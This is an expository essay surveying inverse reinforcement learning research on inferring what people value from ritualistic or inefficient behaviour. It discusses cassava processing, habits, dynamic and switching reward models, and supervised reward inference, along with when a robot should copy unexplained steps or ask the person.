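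The researchers also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. The beliefs that best explained their play described a slower game than the real one. An assistant then used these beliefs to work out where each player expected the craft to go, and chose the action that would come closest to taking it there in the real game. With the assistant, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. On a scale of 1 to 7, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

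Reddy and colleagues say this gives them confidence that the inferred beliefs were accurate. But the assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have made landing easier whatever the players believed. They also acknowledge that people might know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less thought. This experiment tested assistance, so the evidence that the method recovers rewards comes from simulations.

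A larger problem for customs is that the method assumes the designer's model of the world is true. If boiled cassava is harmless in that model, the algorithm could conclude that the cook wants safe food and is needlessly afraid of boiled roots. A robot built to help her on that basis would boil them. Under the optional assumption about realistic expectations, the algorithm can't even represent her fear if no way of preparing cassava causes illness in the designer's model.

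The algorithm can infer only that the woman's beliefs about preparing the roots differ from its own model, as a rain dancer's beliefs also would. Her behaviour can't show whether her beliefs or the model is wrong, but a laboratory can test the roots for cyanide without any theory of what she values.

### When the practitioner doesn't know either

The cook may never have heard of cyanide and may process bitter roots because her mother did. In that case, the learner has attributed to her a belief she doesn't hold.

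*Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) describes a Fijian taboo against women eating certain seafood while pregnant or nursing. Most of the forbidden species are toxic and especially dangerous to fetuses and infants, although the taboo also covers some harmless relatives. Fijians lack precise knowledge of the danger, and most mothers avoid the food because that is the norm. An observer might infer that a mother avoids it because she believes it would harm her baby. That belief would be true of most of the forbidden species, but it is not why most mothers avoid them.

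Cushman argues that such an error can be useful. His subject is rationalisation, in which people act first and then construct beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. Habits, instincts and norms don't work by calculating how to satisfy desires. But learning, natural selection and cultural selection have shaped them, so they tend to suit the world people live in. He represents this shaping process as a function:

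f(objective, environment) = policy

IRL works backwards from a policy to information about the environment and about what is worth pursuing. The beliefs and desires it infers are a "useful fiction" in that they didn't cause the behaviour, but on average the beliefs are true and the desires are worth having. A Fijian mother who decides that a taboo fish must be dangerous can also keep it away from her baby and from sick people.

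Cushman recognises that many fictions could explain any given action. Someone who recoils from a snake might conclude that snakes bite or that they shoot crossbows, and only prior knowledge makes biting the more plausible conclusion. An outsider watching an unfamiliar custom has much less of that knowledge.

In IRL, the purpose of the fiction also matters. An observer may learn something true about fish from it even if it misdescribes the mother. A robot that explains her avoidance as a temporary dislike of the taste might serve her the same fish in a strong sauce.

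*Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020), a commentary published with Cushman's article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, argues that he goes too far in claiming that rationalisation is mostly right on average. It argues that whether rationalisation helps depends on the domain, and that in many important domains it probably doesn't. The objection is particularly serious for ritual. Food taboos are a favourable case for Cushman's claim because eating the wrong thing has physical consequences. A learner that treated every ceremony the same way would look for a hidden physical benefit even in a handshake.

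Van Bavel and colleagues and Gelpi and colleagues argue that rationalisation helps to hold groups together, since people can benefit from sharing a belief even if it is false. If so, when everyone in a village gives the same reason for a custom, their agreement may be better evidence about the village than about what the custom does. In his reply, Cushman accepts that rationalisation has social functions, but he thinks group cohesion mostly explains a more self-serving kind of rationalisation.

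Some commentators, including Roskies, ask whether beliefs and desires really cause behaviour or are only a convenient way to talk about it. We can predict a thermostat by saying that it "wants" the room to be warm. If human desires were also just a way of talking, IRL would have no reward function to discover, whether people were commuting or praying. Cushman replies that experiments show people building causal models, using them to predict the results of possible actions, and choosing accordingly.

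Berthelette and Kalbach question what people gain from better beliefs if custom already leads them to act well. Cushman answers that a person who knows why a custom works can adapt it when circumstances change. The same applies to a learner deciding how much to infer from the behaviour it observes.

### Copying, valuing and explaining

In *Representational Exchange in Human Social Learning* (2022), Vélez, Wu and Cushman describe several ways to learn from another person's actions. They argue that human learning is powerful because people can switch between these methods and combine their results. Methods that require more computation let the learner use what they learn more flexibly.

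| What the learner does | Cost | What it can do with cassava |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the actions | Low | Repeat the steps without knowing why |
| Infers how valuable the actions are | Higher | Recognise that processing is worth the effort, and seek it out elsewhere |
| Infers beliefs and basic rewards | Highest | Skip steps for sweet roots, or find another way to remove the poison |

The last method offers the most only when the inference is correct. A learner that wrongly concludes that the cook ferments the roots because she likes them soft can also devise alternatives, including boiling.

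It would make sense for people to use the more demanding methods only when the result matters enough. *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies* (Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, 2025) tested this with a fishing game, analysing the choices of 226 people. Each of three boats mainly caught one type of fish, and only one type was valuable at any time. Players watched a mentor who always knew which one. Sometimes the best boat was unavailable, so the mentor had to take a poor one. Once the best boat was available again, a player who copied the mentor would still choose the poor boat, while a player who had worked out which fish the mentor wanted would choose the best one.

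On average, players made the choice that fitted the mentor's goal in 62% of these test cases. Raising the value of a catch tenfold made no significant difference. The best-fitting model was a mixture, with a weight of about 0.64 on inferring the goal and the rest on copying the mentor's last action.

This result counts against the idea that people weigh the costs and benefits each time, but the experiment was a weak test for opaque customs. The researchers had told players exactly which fish each boat tended to catch, so players had to infer only what the mentor wanted. With cassava, what the steps do is hidden. Levy and colleagues also suggest that the players' task may have been too easy for the stakes to matter.

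People can also copy an action first and understand it later. Uchiyama and colleagues propose that people who imitate an action gain new experiences, from which they can build a model of the world using their ordinary ways of learning. They call this model-based assimilation and argue that it is less demanding than inferring another person's beliefs. They contrast humans, who readily copy even causally irrelevant actions, with chimpanzees, which tend to copy goals. A learner that copied only the cook's goal of getting a meal would never find out what grating does. Their paper sets out a theory but doesn't test it. With cassava, practice alone might teach a person little, because the harm from leaving out a step takes so long to appear.

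### Treating a failed explanation as a clue

In all the inferences so far, the learner chooses among explanations it can already represent. Uchiyama (2026), in *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment*, considers what to do when none of them fits. He imagines someone who knows nothing about postal services watching a person post a letter. The observer can consider every familiar goal and still not understand why anyone would push paper into a box.

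Uchiyama proposes that after this failure, the observer should look for hidden features of the environment instead of hidden thoughts. He calls this ability "theory of environment", by analogy with theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and want. Both involve imagining situations that would make the action sensible. In theory of mind, as in IRL, the observer searches among known goals, whereas in theory of environment the observer imagines new ways the world might work. The observer then has to test these ideas by acting, since thought alone can't show which is true.

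A low estimate of β could trigger such a search in an IRL system. Bobu and colleagues already treat it as a reason for the robot to stop and ask. Under Uchiyama's proposal, the robot would also investigate its surroundings.

His short paper is theoretical and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show that people respond to puzzling actions in this way. Schachner and Carey's participants often decided instead that the movements themselves were the goal. A failed explanation is also what we should expect if the act is a message or a group convention, so it can't by itself show that something in the environment is hidden. A hidden physical effect becomes more plausible if the steps change with the type of root and people follow them just as carefully when nobody is watching.

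Uchiyama also argues that exploring without guidance is risky, because a single fatal mistake cancels everything gained before it. Social cues help people guess where exploration might be useful, but they don't make it safe. For example, skipping fermentation to find out what it does could poison a family that eats bitter roots.

### When to copy the whole sequence

A robot that takes over the cooking has to decide whether to keep steps it can't explain. Let p be the probability that the steps do something important, L the loss from omitting them if they do, and c the extra cost of keeping them. Copying is better when

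p × L > c

If c is 4 and L is 8, the robot should copy the steps only if it thinks they are more likely than not to matter. If L is 400 because the harm is permanent, a probability above 1% is enough.

A custom's age is limited evidence about p because, as Jagiello and colleagues point out, useless practices can also last for centuries. But even a modest p favours copying when mistakes are serious and slow to appear. Stable conditions also favour copying. In Levy and colleagues' simulations, a learner that kept a record of the mentor's choices did about as well as one that inferred the goal, provided that the same fish usually stayed valuable.

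The robot should copy the whole sequence because the steps may depend on one another. If it tested pressing on freshly grated roots, it might find little benefit and drop the step, although pressing matters more once fermentation has made the mash sour. This mistake is easy to make with an inferred reward, because skipping any step that doesn't visibly contribute to the reward appears to save effort.

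Copying is less safe when conditions change. Cassava plants that lack water produce more of the toxin, according to *Konzo*, so a routine that was enough in ordinary years may leave too much after a drought. A robot that understood the routine's purpose could ferment the mash for longer or reject the batch. Until it understands the purpose, it can follow the cook's routine, test the flour for cyanide, and shorten a step only when tests show that the flour is still safe.

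## Learning from data how people depart from efficiency

Each correction so far starts from a guess about why someone performs a ritual: for the movement itself, as a message, out of convention, or for a hidden practical effect. A designer can instead try to learn from data how people depart from efficient behaviour.

### A baseline for each person

Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Beyond rationality*, propose that people expect each person to be efficient relative to how that person usually moves. An observer who compared everyone with the shortest path would look for a purpose even when someone habitually paced, fidgeted or took the long way round. In the first experiment, participants quickly learned an individual's odd movements and discounted them when inferring what the individual wanted. In the second, participants explained superfluous movements in their own words. Whether they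 mentioned a goal depended on how efficient the individual was relative to its usual movements, not on how direct the path was. The one-page abstract gives no sample sizes, and the size of either effect is unclear.

An IRL algorithm could imitate this by subtracting a person's usual waste:

unexplained effort = (effort taken − least effort possible) − usual waste

For the man who circles a table before shelving his book, the first bracket is 8 − 2 = 6. The rest of the calculation depends on which behaviour sets the baseline. He wastes nothing in his 60 other choices, so a baseline from those leaves all 6 units to explain. If the algorithm has data only from his mornings, his usual waste is 6 and nothing is left to explain. It then treats the circling as his way of walking and infers that he only wants the book on the shelf.

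A personal baseline therefore accounts well for a limp, which affects every walk, and can make an occasional ritual stand out. But it would hide the ritual of someone who touches every door frame he passes. Even when a ritual stands out, the baseline shows only that the behaviour needs explaining.

### Habits that outlive their reward

*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways of choosing an action. A planner predicts what each action will lead to. A habit system stores the average reward each action has earned and favours those with higher averages. The paper illustrates the difference with an experiment by Adams, in which rats learned to press a lever for food. Adams then made the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness, away from the lever. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, while rats with extensive training kept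 pressing.

A habit is therefore evidence about past rewards. Suppose the woman began moving the dish because a lamp dripped, and she still moves it years after the lamp was fixed. A standard IRL algorithm would mistake the past reward for a current one.

Adams's test is less useful when the movement may be its own goal, because there is no separate outcome to spoil. The woman would keep moving the dish whether she did it from habit or because she likes the gesture. Distracting her might help distinguish the two, since Gershman and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on habit when their working memory is busy. If she forgets the dish whenever she is distracted, habit is a poor explanation.

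People allow for habits in others, but probably not enough. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 adults a commuter who took the shortest route home either two or eight times before a new shortcut opened. 94% of participants expected him to use it after two trips, and 86% after eight. Yet in a virtual-maze study they cite, most people missed half of the new shortcuts after nine repetitions. When participants learned that the commuter had kept to his old route, 43% of the two-trip group and 57% of the eight-trip group explained it with words such as "habit" or "routine". A learner trained on people's interpretations of behaviour could therefore underestimate habits too.

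### Rewards that change over time

Motives can also change while someone is acting. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, represent this with a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a reward to every location. The reward at location s and time t is a weighted sum of the maps:

rₜ(s) = Σₖ αₖ,ₜ uₖ(s)

uₖ is a map and αₖ,ₜ is its weight at time t. Each weight is its previous value plus a small random step, so the weights tend to change gradually. The algorithm starts from random maps and weights, then alternates between improving the maps with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the maps fixed, until neither changes much.

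The researchers applied the method to mice that roamed a dark maze for seven hours. The maze had 127 locations, counting junctions and dead ends. For ten thirsty mice, the method found one map with a high reward at the water port and another with a high reward at home. Water mattered more at the start of a trip, and home mattered more after about six seconds. Ten other mice had free access to water outside the maze and no port inside it. For them, the method found a "home" map and a map the researchers called "explore", which had rewards at many places in the maze and made home unattractive. For both groups, the method predicted trips that had not been used to fit it much better than two methods with fixed rewards did.

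The "explore" map gives some hope that the method could work for ritual, because those mice had no evident external reward. But the map describes where the mice went, and calling this exploration is the researchers' interpretation.

Dynamic IRL can represent a fixed sequence if the timing is fixed too. One map can reward the square north of the man's table and penalise the square to the south, and another can reward east and penalise west. By varying the weights on these two maps over time, the algorithm can make each of the four squares the most attractive in turn. After three circuits, it can shift the weight to a third map that rewards the shelf.

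This sequence depends on elapsed time, however, not on his progress. If he stops to cough for three steps, the most attractive square still changes as if he had kept moving. The method also uses the same weights for every trip, so his timing would have to be the same every morning. Ashwood and colleagues selected similar trips partly for this reason. The reward would still be for squares of floor, though each square would be desirable only for a moment.

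### Switching between motives

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides long behaviour into short stretches, each with its own reward, and lets past events affect both rewards and choices. Ke and colleagues found that this worked better than models without history on simulated and real animal data. However, adding history to the state greatly increases the number of states. In the mouse maze, remembering one earlier location as well as the present one turns 127 states into 16,129.

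Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a recurrent neural network instead, which carries a running summary of what has happened so far. At each step it assigns a probability fₖ to each of several intentions, and each intention has its own reward and therefore its own policy πₖ. After seeing the action a in state s, the algorithm updates the probability of intention k:

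wₖ = fₖ πₖ(a | s) / Σⱼ fⱼ πⱼ(a | s)

It then trains the network to predict these probabilities, refits each reward to the steps that probably belong to it, and starts again.

In one test, a simulated character met barriers as it headed for a corner of a grid. Each barrier made it 15 percentage points more likely to give up, to a maximum of 90%. The new method predicted its behaviour best, although a simpler method that tracked only the current intention came close. On the thirsty mice, the new method scored −0.65 on unseen data, compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' method (closer to zero is better). It found three intentions, which the researchers identified as seeking water, going home and exploring.

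This design could represent the man's ritual with two intentions, one rewarding clockwise steps round the table and the other rewarding reaching the shelf. The network would count the circuits and switch intentions after the third, much as a reward machine does with explicit nodes. The design allows the network to learn to count, but twenty identical mornings would be very little data for it.

The explanation would be that he wants to circle and then stops wanting to, which differs from wanting to make exactly three circuits. If a visitor stops him after two when he wants three, he has lost something and a robot should help him finish, whereas a model in which his motive merely switches after three gives no reason to regret the missing circuit. With enough intentions, the method could also assign each step its own motive, which would bring back Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate reward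 for whatever the person does.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to treating movements as rewards. It analyses 159 recordings of mice in an open arena with no explicit reward. It divides their behaviour into ten short units, such as grooming and sniffing, and treats the present unit as the state and the next as the action. The average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with measured dopamine, a brain chemical that carries signals related to reward. This is a rare check against something other than behaviour, but the correlation accounts for only about 9% of the variation. The state also includes no units before the present one. If a mouse always groomed, sniffed, groomed and then reared up, grooming would sometimes be followed by sniffing and sometimes by rearing, so the model would treat a fixed order as partly random.

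### Learning the planner from examples

The methods above still assume that people or animals choose by something like the Boltzmann rule. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the behavioural model itself in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy.

The first algorithm needs some tasks in which the demonstrator's reward is already known. It trains the network to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in those tasks, then holds the network fixed and adjusts the reward in each new task until the predicted behaviour matches the demonstrator's. The second algorithm needs no known rewards. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together, on the assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

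The researchers tested both on simulated demonstrators in small mazes. Some demonstrators were optimal and others had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, with and without random noise. They measured how much of the available reward an agent could collect by planning with the inferred reward.

| Method | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimality | 67.0% |
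| Network trained to assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimality | 86.4% |
| The same, without the optimal start | 2.6% |

Learning the bias helped, but the network was an imprecise planner. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward, while the first algorithm recovered 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from imprecise planning outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

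The last row of the table shows that without the optimal start, the algorithm predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions in rearranged mazes, compared with 64% when it had that start. Yet it learned almost nothing about the reward. This is an experimental example of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and it shows why the designer has to supply either known rewards or an assumption about competence.

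Both algorithms also assume that the demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. The man with the book is efficient on his errands, so inference using a planner learned from them would fail as it does with a calibrated β, by wrongly attributing value to something on the floor to explain the circling. Rewards in these experiments could depend on location but not on the action, so the circling could hardly be explained any other way.

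### Supervised reward inference

Schwarzer and colleagues leave out the planner. They train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the reward behind each. Behaviour can then be evidence of what someone wants even when it isn't an attempt to get it.

Each training task contains some recorded behaviour and a sample of states with their true rewards. One network, f, condenses the recordings T into a list of numbers. A second, g, takes that list and a state S and predicts the reward there. Training minimises the average squared error:

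E[(g(S, f(T)) − R(S))²]

The labelled states do not have to appear in the recordings. This matters because a robot may later visit places the person never went, and it needs accurate rewards there too.

The prediction that minimises squared error is an average. Suppose the training data contain 100 households in which someone moves an empty dish before dinner. Moving the dish is worth 10 to the person in 70 of them and nothing in the other 30. If the recordings look the same, the best prediction by this measure is 7 for every household.

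Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the number of tasks grows, the predicted reward approaches this average for every state and every kind of recording that can occur in training. They also prove that a policy that is best for the average reward earns the most on average over the possible rewards, because a policy's expected return is a sum of rewards, so averaging the rewards gives the same result as averaging the returns. If moving the dish takes 1 unit of effort, a robot should keep the gesture in all 100 households. It will be wrong in 30 of them, but no method could do better from those recordings alone.

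The theorem requires a network flexible enough to represent the right answer, training that finds the best possible fit, and labelled states from everywhere the robot might go. The behaviour at deployment must also come from the same distribution as the behaviour in training.

An unfamiliar ritual can break this last condition in two ways. It may involve movements that never occur in training, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee about the prediction. Or the movements may be familiar but mean something else. Suppose that in another region only 5 households in 100 value the gesture. The correct average there is 0.5, which is less than the effort, so the robot should skip the gesture. A network trained in the first region would still predict 7, and no one could detect the mistake from the recordings.

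The researchers tested the method in cases where the condition holds, using a simulated robot arm and, in most tests, 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. They scored performance from 0, for staying at the starting distance from the goal, to 1, for being at the goal throughout.

In one test, the demonstrator only reached towards where an object should go, without picking it up. A robot trained on the inferred reward moved the object and scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a robot trained on the true reward. In a harder test, the demonstrator drew circles round a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal. The method scored 0.93 on reaching the goal, compared with 0.96 for the true reward. Three standard imitation methods scored zero or below in both tests, but they had no access to the training rewards, so the comparison mainly shows how badly they perform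 with such demonstrations.

In this experiment, circling the wrong place was a code for the right location, and the reward was always for getting something to the right location, never for the circling itself. The experiment shows that a network can learn to decode odd movements, even ones that look like ritual and would defeat any method that assumes efficiency. It doesn't test whether a network can tell when someone values the circles themselves.

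The method also needs a lot of data for precise tasks. With 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states in each, its score on the circling demonstrations fell to 0.50 for reaching and 0.02 for moving an object. When the labels missed part of the space, the robot sometimes found places where the network wrongly predicted a high reward. On Shah and colleagues' mazes, a version of the method matched or beat their first algorithm with every type of demonstrator. This suggests that the obstacle posed by their imprecise planner can be avoided, though all of these demonstrators were simulated too.

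### Declaring how far each person falls short

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, need no paired rewards. Instead, someone has to declare the most that each demonstrator could be losing compared with the best behaviour. Let d list the share of time a person spends on each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The method keeps every reward function r for which

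max over d′ of (r·d′) − r·d ≤ ε

where ε is the declared loss. It does this for each demonstrator and keeps only the rewards that pass every test.

If the declarations are right, the true reward always stays in the set of candidate rewards, and adding demonstrators can only narrow that set. Kim and colleagues prove that enough varied demonstrators can narrow it to roughly the right rewards, even if none of them is close to optimal. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error while the error bound for their own method approaches zero.

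For a ritual, the declaration determines the answer. Suppose the man can only circle or walk straight, and let x be the net value of circling. The method makes rewards non-negative and scales them to add up to 1, so the net value of walking straight is 1 − x. He always circles, so his loss is 1 − 2x if x is below one half, and zero otherwise.

| Declared maximum loss | Values of x that remain |
|---|---|
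| 0 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 |

Declaring a loss of 0 means assuming that circling is at least as good for him as walking straight. To allow that circling might be worthless, we have to declare a loss of 1, and then his behaviour rules nothing out.

Adding demonstrators can introduce a different error if they don't share the same reward. Suppose his brother always walks straight, and someone declares both men optimal. The only value consistent with both men being optimal is x = 0.5, so the method infers that neither brother cares which way he walks, even though each may care a great deal.

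### Where the labels come from

Supervised reward inference and the feasible-set method both avoid assuming a particular bias, but each requires a person to judge the gesture before the algorithm starts. In supervised reward inference, whoever labels the woman's dinners has to decide whether the gesture is worth 10 or 0. In the feasible-set method, someone has to decide whether she loses anything by making it. These judgements are the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable, and both methods take them in as data.

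Reward labels are easy to get in a simulation because the researcher wrote the rewards. In a laboratory, an experimenter can pay people for landing a spacecraft in a game and be fairly sure what they want. But an experimenter can't assign reverence for an ancestor like this, and paying people to perform a ceremony would mostly show how they behave for money.

The labels can still be useful, because people who know a custom well may label it better than a designer could model it, and others can inspect and dispute a label more easily than an assumption in a formula. But more data cannot correct a mistake that the labellers share. If they treat every ceremony as wasted effort, the network will learn to do the same, and Schwarzer and colleagues' theorem implies that it will do so more precisely as the data grow. The researchers describe learning from estimated rewards as an important open problem.

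### Noticing that no available reward fits

A more modest goal is for the algorithm to detect when it has no good explanation. Bobu and colleagues' robot arm showed that a low β can serve as a warning, but it doesn't distinguish an aimless person from one whose aim is missing from the algorithm's list.

Comparing the reward model with a predictor that ignores goals can separate the two. Suppose the algorithm learns from 15 of the man's mornings and then predicts the other five. If the only available reward is for reaching the shelf, the best β is again 0, which gives all five long routes a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The goal-free predictor counts how often he took each route, adding one imaginary example of each so that neither has a probability of zero. It gives each long route a probability of 16/17 and all five about 0.74, some 24 times higher than the reward model does. If the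 man chose at random, the goal-free predictor would have no such advantage. A large gap means the behaviour has a pattern that none of the available rewards explains.

Ashwood and colleagues similarly compared their model with a random policy on unseen trips. The comparison shows the model has captured something about behaviour, but a model can beat random guessing and still miss a ritual, so the goal-free predictor is a more useful baseline.

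The warning fails when the list of rewards is so flexible that a false one, such as a reward for squares of floor, can predict the man's mornings well. Shah and colleagues' result shows that this can happen, since their better predictor had the worse reward. A designer can partly guard against it by testing predictions after a change, such as moving the table.

Kim and colleagues' method has a different limitation. Contradictory demonstrations never leave the set of rewards empty, because a reward that gives every action the same value makes all behaviour optimal and so passes every test. Contradictions show up instead as a set that has shrunk to little more than this reward, as it did for the two brothers.

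### Asking the person

When an algorithm detects that its model fits a person's behaviour poorly, the obvious next step is to ask the person about it. How reliable the answer is depends on the question.

"Why do you do it?" is the least reliable question to ask about a ritual. Many participants can only appeal to tradition, and others, like the Jain worshippers, give incompatible reasons for the same act. A person who has no reason may still care about the ritual. Suppose that 70% of people who value a ceremony and 80% of those who don't say "we have always done it". If someone was initially as likely to value the ceremony as not, this answer lowers the probability that they value it from 50% to only about 47%. When people do give a reason, it may be a rationalisation of the kind Cushman describes.

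Questions about the rules should work better. The man probably knows whether four circuits would be wrong, whether he may go the other way round, and whether he has to start again after an interruption. Someone who performs or teaches a ritual has to know such things, even if nobody has ever told him what it is for. His answers would also cover cases that never came up in 20 identical mornings. But they would describe only what counts as doing the ritual correctly, and he could know that even if the ritual bored him.

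Questions about what someone would mind fall in between. The woman may exaggerate how much the dish matters because her family is listening, or play it down because the habit embarrasses her. A robot could ask her in private and compare her answer with what she does when the gesture is inconvenient, but interpreting that choice again requires assumptions about how she chooses.

This ordering is a judgement about what performers are likely to know, not the result of an experiment that checked their answers against an independent measure of what they value. Such a measure would need its own theory. A robot can still learn something useful without an explanation of the ritual. It might ask the woman whether it should move the dish on evenings when she is ill. If she says yes, she probably cares that someone moves it. If she says to leave it until she is better, moving it for her wouldn't help.
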